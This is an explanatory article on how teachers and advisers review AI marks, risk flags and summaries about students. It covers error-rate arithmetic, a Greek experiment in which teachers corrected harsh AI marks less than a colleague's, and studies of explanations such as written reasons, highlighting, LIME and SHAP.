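# Human review of AI recommendations about students

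## How people review what AI says about students

Human review of AI recommendations about students means that a teacher, adviser, proctor or official checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced about a student, before or after it takes effect. Schools and universities usually promise such a check when they use software to mark work, identify students who may drop out or cheat, or summarize long files. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 545 American schoolteachers, found that 62% had used AI in their jobs. Of those, 41% had used it to communicate with parents or write reports, and 15% to grade or comment on students' work. Only 23% of all the teachers said their school had a formal policy on how teachers use AI, so many presumably set their own rules for checking its output.

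The reviewer is the person who checks the AI's output. Designers call a system "human in the loop" when the reviewer can accept, change or reject that output. An override is the reviewer's decision to change or reject it.

### Scores, flags and summaries

A score is a number or a grade, commonly a suggested exam mark. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on about 28 scripts from a university mathematics exam. They propose a workflow in which the model gives each answer a mark, a rationale and a confidence level, and the instructor approves, revises or rejects the mark. Another kind of score, a risk score, estimates how likely a student is to have a particular outcome, such as not graduating on time.

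A flag singles out a student, or a piece of work or footage, for attention. For example, detection software may flag an essay as probably machine-written. Of the teachers in an Ipsos poll who had used such software, 13% relied on it a lot to decide whether work was the student's own, 38% relied on it a little and 48% not at all. Many flags are based on risk scores. The school picks a cut-off and the software lists every student who scores above it.

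Special education teachers in the United States use AI to summarise individualized education programs (IEPs), the plans that set out what support a student with a disability receives, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025).

What counts as an error depends on whether the AI produces a flag, a mark or a summary. A flag is either right or wrong, but a mark can be off by any amount, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a mistake. In the mathematics exam, the best model's total differed from the human graders' by 8 points on average. A summary can omit the one fact that mattered even if every sentence in it is accurate.

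### From output to consequence

Suppose a risk score puts a sixteen-year-old on a list of likely dropouts because she has missed a lot of school. What happens to her next depends on four things.

One is what her adviser sees. It may be a name with a red mark beside it, or it may include an explanation, meaning whatever the interface shows about why the AI gave its output: highlighted words, listed factors, a written reason. The order matters too, at least in principle. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, distinguish a concurrent arrangement, where the teacher sees the AI's prediction before deciding, from a sequential one, where the teacher commits to a judgement and then sees the prediction. (Their 59 trainee teachers predicted students' grades about equally well either way.)

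Some systems let an adviser remove a flag, some accept only a comment, and some accept no input. If the adviser decides the flag is wrong but doesn't record that decision, the flag stays on the screen, and the next person to open the file may assume it is correct. Finally, a counsellor calls the student in, or a letter goes home. If the software sends the letter overnight, even a careful review the next morning comes too late to stop it.

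In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence for AI oversight in general (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) and ask what the overseer needs to carry it out. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to intervene. If any of these is missing, the review fails. The researchers warn in particular about schemes that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

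### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It is the danger most people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

Reviewers also tend to reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or, when people cling to their own first judgement, self-anchoring bias. This results in a wrong override, where the reviewer replaces a correct output with an incorrect one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses the more neutral terms over-reliance, for accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice.

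Even careful reviewers can wrongly override an AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and that rubber-stamping feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate a system's accuracy, even after seeing its statistics. A conscientious teacher is probably more likely than a lazy one to override the AI wrongly for these reasons.

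### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces mistakes depends on three rates. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The mistakes that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

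In a constructed example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs with e = 10%, so 100 are wrong and 900 are right. A reviewer with d = 50% and w = 10% corrects 50 of the errors but adds 90 new ones. That leaves 140 errors, or 14%, which is worse than the 10% the school would have had with no review. If the reviewer still corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes only 2% of the right outputs (w = 2%), the review adds 18 errors and the total falls to 68, or 6.8%.

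Subtracting the final error rate from e gives the gain from review, which is e·d − (1 − e)·w. Review therefore helps only if e·d exceeds (1 − e)·w. Put another way, d has to be more than (1 − e)/e times as large as w, and that multiple climbs steeply as the AI improves:

| AI error rate (e) | d must exceed w by a factor of | Highest tolerable w if d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
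| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% |

A more accurate AI thus leaves less room for review to help. Review can gain at most e. With a 2% error rate, a reviewer who wrongly overrides one in fifty correct outputs does more harm than good, even after catching nearly every error. Overriding at random makes d equal to w and does more harm than good with any system that is right more than half the time.

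In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) considered the case where the AI is more accurate than the person and, if both reached the same answer, that answer is the final decision. They proved that the pair is then more accurate than the AI alone if and only if the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones.

Real reviewers often fail this test. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants corrected the AI in 9.7% of all trials and wrongly overrode it in 20.8%, which raised the error rate from 25% to about 36%. These were ordinary car buyers, but professionals can also do worse than the AI alone. In one of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed,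 twelve radiologists classified knee lesions with help from a simulated AI. By the researchers' counts, the radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a very good rate, but wrongly overrode 20% of its correct answers. They were right in 77% of cases, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

Without the AI, the radiologists had been right in 76% of cases, so it still helped them slightly. Whether review works depends on what it is compared with. A school that would otherwise rely on the teacher alone can gain from pairing the teacher with an AI, even if the pair does worse than the AI alone.

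Findings in the wider literature are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with losses where the AI was stronger and gains where the human was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined those studies and argue that this picture is too pessimistic, because most of the studies never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 they counted did so, and results there looked somewhat better, though the evidence is tentative and correlational. In schools, the time it takes to get this feedback varies a good deal. An instructor can have a disputed mark checked within days, but an adviser who overrides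 a dropout prediction may wait years to learn the outcome.

The formula also counts all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that overriding a wrong output produces a right one. That assumption holds for a yes-or-no flag, but a reviewer can change a mark from one wrong number to another. The formula fits summaries worst, because a teacher may keep most of a summary, reword a sentence and never notice what is missing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that studies of reliance have typically used systems that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject.

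### False alarms

A false alarm is a flag on a student who does not have the problem the system screens for. When the problem is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the system looks accurate.

In another hypothetical example, a school has 1,000 students, of whom 50 will drop out. Its system flags 40 of the 50, along with 10% of the other 950, which is 95 students. Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. An adviser who hears that the system "catches 80% of dropouts" could easily think that a flagged student has an 80% chance of dropping out. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how it combines with the bias of a system whose training data contain few cases of one kind. If 200 of the 1,000 students were going to drop out, the same system would flag 240 students, and two thirds of those flags would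 be right.

Review helps when the two constructed examples are combined. Of the 135 flags, 70% are wrong, so a reviewer has far more mistakes to correct. A reviewer with the same habits that did harm earlier (d = 50%, w = 10%) would clear about half of the 95 students flagged by mistake and wrongly drop 4 of the 40 flagged correctly, which cuts the mistakes among the 135 students from 95 to about 52. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a friendly conversation, missing 4 students who needed one may be worse than holding some 48 unnecessary ones. If it leads to an accusation of cheating, wrongly accusing some 48 students is much worse than missing 4 who cheated.

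The 10 future dropouts whom the system missed are a separate matter. A reviewer who sees only flags never sees them.

### Where a reviewer's advantage comes from

Schools can design three features of a review, and researchers can test them: whether the reviewer sees reasons for the output, whether the reviewer can override it easily, and whether the reviewer can use and record relevant facts missing from the AI's data, such as a bereavement, an illness or a job. Seeing reasons ought to help reviewers spot the AI's mistakes, although it may also just make the output more persuasive. Making overrides easy does not help by itself, because it makes bad overrides as easy as good ones.

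Human review can improve accuracy only if the reviewer has some advantage over the AI. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes up a point from earlier work that designers should identify the source of any gain from pairing a person with a model, rather than assume there will be one. Someone reviewing recommendations about students must either notice errors or have information the AI lacks.

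Noticing errors means reading the same evidence better than the AI did. For example, a teacher sees that the model misread a line of a proof or counted a school trip as five days of absence. Adding information means using facts the AI didn't have, and the AI may have made no error with the evidence it was given. A student's absences are real and the score follows from them, but the adviser knows that her father was dying and that she is now back in class. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic illustration, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Campagner and colleagues use Meehl's term, "broken leg" cases, and their condition requires people to find real ones more often than they invent exceptions.

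How much a reviewer can add depends on how much their information overlaps with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap on a scale from zero, where the person and the AI use entirely separate evidence, to one, where the person already has everything the AI has. When the overlap is low, the person always gains from seeing the AI's output. At intermediate levels, a weak AI can make the person's judgement worse, because people count the shared evidence twice. For example, an adviser worried by a student's failing grades may take a high risk score as independent confirmation, even though the AI calculated the score from those same grades.

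Reviewers need to know what information the AI has, but often they do not. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) gives the example of child-welfare screening, where the model has administrative records and the worker has what a caller says on the telephone. It cites field research in which people were often unaware of which information only they had. An adviser who is similarly unaware may leave out a student's bereavement, assuming that the AI's score already accounts for it.

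## Greek teachers asked to correct wrong marks

A reviewer who has no more information than the AI can still help by noticing its errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers do this when the error is in plain view. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they had been told it came from an AI. When it was too high, the researchers found no clear difference.

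### The task

The teachers all worked in ordinary day schools. The researchers invited them through official school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher began by marking a sample exercise, which showed how generously he or she normally marked.

The main exercise was in the teacher's own subject (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek). It had five parts, and a checklist beside it showed which parts the student had got right. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. This was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four parts right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one part right and deserved 2. A computer picked the version and the label at random for each teacher. The researchers, not an AI, made up the marks, with help from a focus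 group. They also checked ChatGPT's marking to make sure that an AI could plausibly make such errors.

Each teacher then entered the mark the work deserved, from 0 to 10. The researchers call the distance between that mark and the fair one the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

If a teacher sees the harsh version and raises the 5 to a 6, the gap from the fair mark of 8 is |6 − 8| = 2. Leaving the 5 unchanged gives a gap of 3, and raising it to 8 gives a gap of 0. The measure ignores direction, so a 9 and a 7 both give a gap of 1.

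### Harsh and lenient errors

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

With harsh marks, the gap was 0.30 points larger under the AI label. That is 22% of the average gap under the colleague label, the figure the researchers publicised. The 0.30 comes from a regression that compares teachers within the same county and subject field and adjusts for age, education, experience and usual generosity. Adjusting only for county and field gives 0.26. The raw averages (1.386 and 1.586 in the article's text, slightly different from its table) are only 0.20 apart, or about 14%. Such adjustments are normal in a randomised experiment, where they mainly reduce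 noise, but the effect is best thought of as somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

An effect of 0.30 could mean that ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 alone instead of giving an 8, or that a large number of teachers each raised the mark slightly less. The averages fit either pattern, so they don't show how many students the difference would affect.

The teachers' performance under both labels is arguably the more worrying result. The suggested mark started 3 points off, and the answer was on the screen. Yet teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, removing only a little over half of the error. With the AI label, they removed a little under half. They corrected less of the error in lenient marks, about 36% under the colleague label and 40% under the AI label. When the researchers write that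 teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well", they mean equally well under the two labels. Teachers finished closer to the fair mark after a harsh AI mark than after a lenient one, perhaps because many of them don't like giving a student 2 out of 10.

The lenient result is also less conclusive than it sounds. Its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to +0.41, so the AI label could have had as large an effect there as it did with harsh marks. Showing that the direction of the error matters requires evidence that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two sets of teachers as independent, gives a difference of 0.41 points with a margin of about 0.55, which doesn't rule out zero. Goulas and colleagues do report a significant difference in a model combining all the teachers. The asymmetry is plausible but less secure than the finding about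 harsh marks.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, which normally guards against choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the results. The public entry, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes a simpler design, with 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and no mention of harsh and lenient versions. Its main outcome was how close teachers came to the first grader's mark, not to a fair mark. For harsh marks this difference probably matters little, since a teacher who moves from the first grader's 5 towards a fair 8 gets farther from the 5 by as much as she gets closer to the 8. The split into harsh and lenient matters more because it gives the researchers two chances to find an effect instead of one. The harsh result is still strong enough to allow for this, since a gap this large would turn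 up only about three times in a thousand if the label made no difference.

### Younger and more confident teachers

In the harsh version, the label had the largest effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower.

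Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, turned this into the claim that young, highly educated and tech-confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. But in the article, the researchers note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age, and advise caution about the differences between groups. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both.

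The press release also goes beyond these figures, which measure only how much the label changed a teacher's marking. Younger teachers could show the largest effect and still correct AI marks better than older teachers do, if they corrected their colleagues' marks even better.

### Did teachers think the AI was competent?

After marking, the teachers rated the grader, human or AI, on ability, intent, comprehension, responsibility and fairness. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the label's effect into a part that runs through one of these perceptions and a remainder. By their account, perceived ability carries 73% of the effect with harsh marks and perceived responsibility 47%. (They analysed each perception separately, so the shares overlap and can add up to more than 100%. They also divided by 0.30, whereas the two parts in their own table add up to about 0.34, which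 would make the shares 64% and 42%.)

The researchers suggest that teachers left the harsh AI's mark alone because they thought it was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both the harsh and lenient versions. Interviewed for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" and called the contrast between what teachers said about AI and what they did the most surprising finding.

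It is hard to see how both statements can be true. The part of the effect that runs through perceived ability is the product of two links, the AI label's effect on perceived ability and the relation between perceived ability and the gap. The researchers report a positive product, 0.218, so both links must have the same sign. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, then teachers who thought more of the grader came closer to the fair mark, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. If teachers who thought highly of the grader did leave its mark alone, then the AI label must have raised perceived ability, which contradicts the reported ratings. The main text gives the product but not the two links, and it leaves the ratings under each label to a supplement.

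Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's deficit in perceived ability was smaller with harsh marks than with lenient ones, and suggest that harshness works as a sign of competence. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence." But the harsh AI was still seen as less able than an equally harsh colleague, which is the comparison the mediation analysis makes.

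Teachers rated the AI about the same whether it was harsh or lenient, but they rated the colleague lower when the colleague was harsh. This suggests that teachers may have been unusually ready to overrule a colleague who had been unfair to a student, rather than deferring to a harsh AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggested mark.

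The timing of the ratings is also a problem. Teachers rated the AI after marking, so a teacher who had just left the AI's 5 in place had a reason to rate it as capable. The researchers sensibly chose this order so that the questions would not influence the marks, and they call the mediation results suggestive.

Goulas and colleagues recommend that AI tools signal competence and accountability, so that teachers scrutinise AI advice as closely as human advice. But if their own explanation is right, signals of competence would make teachers even less likely to correct a harsh mark.

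### Illness, learning difficulties and family

Nearly half of the teachers surveyed (48%) used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but the teachers' average willingness to let it mark was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. In optional comments at the end of the survey, one teacher asked whether an AI could take account of a student's absence through illness, or of lessons missed because the teacher was away. Another wrote that learning difficulties influence grading. A third mentioned abused children, the children of drug addicts, and a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. About three in four of the comments that expressed reservations concerned moral questions and individual circumstances. The rest concerned technical limits, such as how well AI handles a particular subject.

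These comments describe missing context, but the teachers in the experiment knew nothing about the student except five answers, so they could contribute only by noticing the error. If they had known more and acted on it, that would have counted against them in the grading fairness gap. A teacher who lets an undeserved 5 stand for the sake of the child from Egypt has a gap of 3, the same as a teacher who wasn't paying attention.

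Whether that teacher has made a mistake depends on what the mark is for. If it certifies what a student knows, it is better to record her illness in a note or use it to decide whether she may resit. If the mark decides whether she repeats the year, many teachers would want the illness to count. A school that asks teachers to review AI marks would do well to decide first what the marks are for, because otherwise two conscientious reviewers could override the same mark in opposite directions.

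### An easy task with nothing at stake

Each teacher corrected one exercise by a fictional student, so nobody was going to appeal the mark, and the median teacher finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes. Teachers saw no explanation from the AI, no confidence level and no record of its past accuracy. The researchers deliberately made the error obvious with a checklist so they could separate reluctance to override an AI from failure to spot its mistake. In real marking, the reviewer has to find the error first. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely on the AI more or push them to judge for themselves.

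The most important limit for schools is that every suggested mark was wrong, so the error rate (e) was 100%. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how well teachers correct errors (d), but none of how often they change correct marks to wrong ones (w). A teacher who distrusts all AI marks on principle would do well in this experiment, but could spoil many correct marks when reviewing a system that is right nine times out of ten.

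### What teachers say, and what the logs show

In interviews, teachers who use AI marking tools say they are firmly in charge. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried a marking tool called Colleague AI with their own classes. The teachers liked its written comments but distrusted its scores, with some reason. One found that it had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10. Another said it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. An engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant and added, "I still review and make final grading decisions." *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the same pilot, reports that teachers often disregarded or adjusted the scores.

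The evidence for what these teachers did is mostly their own word, as both reports acknowledge, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. The teachers' accounts may well be true. Tian and colleagues' analysis of the logs shows that the AI graded 92.2% of submitted work in the median classroom, but it doesn't include how often a teacher changed a mark. The Greek teachers also expressed doubts about AI marking, but still left much of an obvious error in place.

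Teachers' general opinions of AI may not predict how they judge a particular mark. In *Human or AI?* (2025), a comparison of scores for design work, teachers doubted that the AI understood empathy and context. The researchers then showed them unlabelled scores from an AI, a teaching assistant and a mixture of the two. Teachers mostly preferred the assistant's score for six of the ten samples and the AI's for the other four.

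Even logs that record overrides are hard to interpret. According to *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), users of the study platform Studitory overrode only 92 of 3,166 AI marks (2.9%) in the first weeks after launch. Nobody recorded a reason for any of these overrides.

The 2.9% could mean that the marks were good or that hardly anyone checked them, and the developers concede that they can't tell which from the logs. The rate also doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. To find out, a school would need someone who hasn't seen the AI's marks to re-mark some of the work, including work where the reviewer changed nothing.

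Some designers try to build checking into the tool. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a system for marking project reports in which the instructor decides, for each criterion, whether to rely on the AI's score or treat it as a suggestion. The AI must support its comments with excerpts from the report, so that instructors are less likely to accept them passively. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave 11 teaching assistants an AI tool for commenting on 1,366 economics essays. The AI judged whether each essay covered each item in the rubric, and the teaching assistants could reverse its judgements. The boxes for the final comments and score started empty, whereas the Greek teachers started from a 5. The teaching assistants said the tool made the AI's mistakes easy to find and correct.

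In ordinary marking, lenient errors may be harder to notice than harsh ones, whoever made them. If the AI wrongly says that an essay never mentions substitutes, the assistant can look for the passage and find it, but she has less reason to look if the AI says the point is covered. The Greek checklist removed this difficulty because it showed missing answers as plainly as correct ones.

### The follow-up trials

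The Greek researchers have registered two further trials. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025) tests whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI marks from bad ones. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) would address two gaps in the first experiment. Each of 3,000 teachers would receive a real handwritten script with a randomly chosen student name on it. A thousand would mark it without AI, a thousand could consult an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand would have a specially trained assistant that gives fair guidance to half of them and harsh guidance to the other half.

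The group without AI would show what mark teachers give without a suggestion. The group with fair guidance would show whether teachers accept good advice, which the Greek experiment could not test. The random names would show whether teachers mark the same work differently depending on who they think wrote it, and whether an AI reduces or increases that difference. The trial has no lenient assistant, so it won't show whether teachers treat generous AI errors differently from harsh ones.

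The trial was due to run from January to July 2026. Its registry entry lists no results, and in August 2026 Monash Business School still described research on AI and teachers' biases as a future project.

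## Experiments on showing reviewers the AI's reasons

The Greek teachers who corrected wrong marks were not shown any reasons for those marks. Reasons help reviewers catch mistakes only if reviewers can tell good reasons from bad ones. Otherwise, reasons make them agree with the AI more often, or less often when the reasons look suspect. To find out which happens, researchers have to count both the AI errors that reviewers correct and the right answers that they change to wrong ones. A useful explanation increases the first number or reduces the second, without a matching loss in the other. An explanation that is merely persuasive reduces both.

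### GPT-4's verdicts on tutors' praise

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, with advice from GPT-4, to judge whether tutors had praised a student well. The tutors' responses came from a training exercise with a simulated student who had solved a maths problem. The researchers counted praise as good if it was sincere and specific and credited effort, so "good job" did not qualify. Two senior tutors labelled 216 responses as effective or not, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

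GPT-4 matched these expert labels on 88% of the responses, but for the experiment the researchers fixed its accuracy at 80%, so it was right on 16 of every 20 items. The participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online, first took a short lesson on effective praise and then judged 20 responses with each of five interfaces. One interface had no AI, one showed only GPT-4's verdict, and the other three added a written reason, highlighting of the words that counted as good praise, or both.

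| Interface | Accuracy (tutors / lay people) | Right when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 48% / 46% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 34% / 25% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% / 74.8% | 25% / 20% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 35% / 21% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
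| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 72.9% / 76.8% | 28% / 16% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

People did better with the AI than without it, but neither group reached the AI's own 80% accuracy with any interface. By the error formula, reviewers of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time improve on its accuracy only if they correct its errors at more than four times the rate at which they overturn its right answers. Tutors who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 34% of its errors and overturned 21% of its right answers. For every 20 responses, they fixed about 1.4 mistakes and added 3.3.

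Written reasons made people accept more of the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. Highlighting had no clear effect on how often people overrode right verdicts or wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Tutors' accuracy rose slightly with written reasons, from 70.3% to 72.6%, as one would expect if the reasons simply made them more likely to follow an AI that was usually right. If tutors reacted the same way to a worse AI, written reasons would lower their accuracy once the AI was wrong more than about 36% of the time.

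Explanations also took time to read. A tutor would need about 10 minutes to check 100 responses with the verdict alone, and 17 to 20 minutes with an explanation.

The most quoted finding is that experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. When shown only the AI's verdict, they rejected 21% of its correct answers, compared with 13% for lay people. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tutors' scepticism or confidence in their own expertise. But the tutors also caught more of the AI's errors, so they were less inclined to follow its advice in general. They were also not very expert. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they did no better than the lay people. The result is a warning about reviewers who overestimate their expertise, but it gives little guidance about teachers with twenty years' experience who do know more than the AI.

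The AI also tended to make mistakes on harder cases. Working alone, both groups misjudged about half of the responses that the AI got wrong, but only about a quarter of the rest. Some of these cases were probably hard for experts too, since the two senior tutors did not always agree (their kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). A few of the overrides counted as wrong may have been defensible.

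The researchers ask whether such decisions need a person at all, and suggest that several AI models voting together might do better than a person with an AI. In their test, a vote among three models reached 88.9%, half a percentage point more than the best single model. They also ask who would be responsible for errors, which voting doesn't settle.

### Biographies with different words highlighted

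Showing people an AI's reasons can also make them less willing to agree with it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) gave 600 lay people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI suggested an answer for each biography and got 8 right. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes: it labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

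A third of the participants saw only the guess. Another third also saw highlighting of words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "students", and the rest saw highlighting of words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies, so the highlighted words were the real basis of each model's guess. They chose biographies on which both models made the same guess, so the advice was identical.

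Participants were right 59.5% of the time with no highlighting, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, differences small enough to be chance. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, reports that the override rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered words than with job-related ones. The extra overrides were no more likely to be right. Compared with people who saw no highlighting, those who saw gendered words wrongly overrode significantly more of the AI's correct guesses.

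After the task, participants who had seen highlighting rated how fair the AI's procedure was. Those who gave the lowest rating had overridden 52% of its guesses, and those who gave the highest had overridden 31%. The ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same at every rating, so participants who thought the procedure was unfair overrode more of the AI's right guesses as well as more of its wrong ones.

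Highlighting gendered words made the errors more even between women and men. Without highlighting, people wrongly classified 41% of the women professors as teachers, but only 22% of the men. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell from about 19 percentage points to about 10, because people misclassified fewer women and more men. De-Arteaga nonetheless told Gallaga that explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". Whether the smaller gap is fairer depends on whether it matters how the gap shrank. A school that measured only the gap would see an improvement, even though its reviewers had become no better at spotting mistaken guesses.

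The job-related words are arguably more troubling for schools. They looked like sensible reasons, yet the model that used them was wrong just as often. People shown these highlights corrected fewer of the AI's errors about men than people shown no highlights. A risk score that lists absences and failed courses will also look sensible, even when it is wrong about the student.

Both experiments fit the wider research. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments in which an AI advised people, found that explanations often failed to help people rely on the AI appropriately and in many cases made matters worse. Explanations could raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. The pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant effect of explanations on joint performance. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations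 with no information in them could produce about as much trust as real ones. They also mention an exception, an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which explanations improved accuracy a great deal.

### How software lists the factors behind a prediction

GPT-4 can write out a reason, but the models that predict dropout or exam results usually produce only a number. Separate software then works out which facts about the student affected that number most. The two most popular methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

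*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes how LIME works. The software takes one student's record and generates many slightly different artificial records, with, for example, a few more absences or a little less time on quizzes. It runs the model on each one, then fits a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, to the results, counting the records most like the real student's more heavily. The facts with the largest weights in that formula become the list of factors.

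SHAP measures how much each fact moves the prediction away from the average. In a constructed example, a model gives the average student a 70% chance of passing. It gives Maria 50% if it uses only her absences, 60% if it uses only her quiz results, and 30% if it uses both. Adding her absences first lowers the prediction by 20 points, and adding them second lowers it by 30, so SHAP assigns them the average, −25. Her quiz results lower it by 10 points if added first and 20 if added second, so they get −15. Together they account for the 40-point gap between Maria and the average student. The number of combinations doubles with every additional fact, so in practice the software estimates these values from a sample of combinations.

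A third family of methods looks for counterfactuals, such as the smallest change to Maria's record that would turn a predicted fail into a pass.

These methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. Suppose the model treats all students with more than 20 absences alike, and Maria has 40. Small changes around 40 don't change her prediction, so LIME may give absences almost no weight. SHAP compares her with other students and may rank absences first. Both lists describe how the model behaves, not what caused Maria's difficulties.

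### Different methods, different factors

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) tested how much explanations of student predictions depend on the method used. They trained models to predict who would pass each of five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss university, and applied five explanation methods to the same 100 students in each course. Two close variants of SHAP agreed with each other, as expected, but LIME differed from all the other methods in every course. In a signal-processing course, LIME placed all the importance on the second half of the course, while one of the counterfactual methods highlighted behaviour in the first week. The choice of method would therefore affect whether an adviser asked a student about her recent work or about how she started the course.

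In that course, the five methods' top-five lists overlapped somewhat, containing 13 different factors out of a possible 25. But across the five courses, the factors listed depended more on the method than on the course.

Nobody knows the true list, so it is hard to say which method is right. Swamy and colleagues ran a partial check on the signal-processing course, whose instructor had mapped which weeks depended on which. Week 5 built on week 4, so a good explanation of week 5 results should point to what students did in week 4. The three methods did this to some extent, but LIME missed week 9's connection to the earlier weeks.

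In a second experiment, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, tested whether teachers could pick out the better explanation. They showed 21 university educators three unlabelled charts of what mattered in a course. One came from LIME, one from SHAP, and the third was deliberately wrong, with some signs of success presented as signs of failure. Each educator did this for two courses, and only three trusted the same method both times. The published percentages imply that they chose the wrong chart 12 times out of 42, compared with about 14 if they had picked at random.

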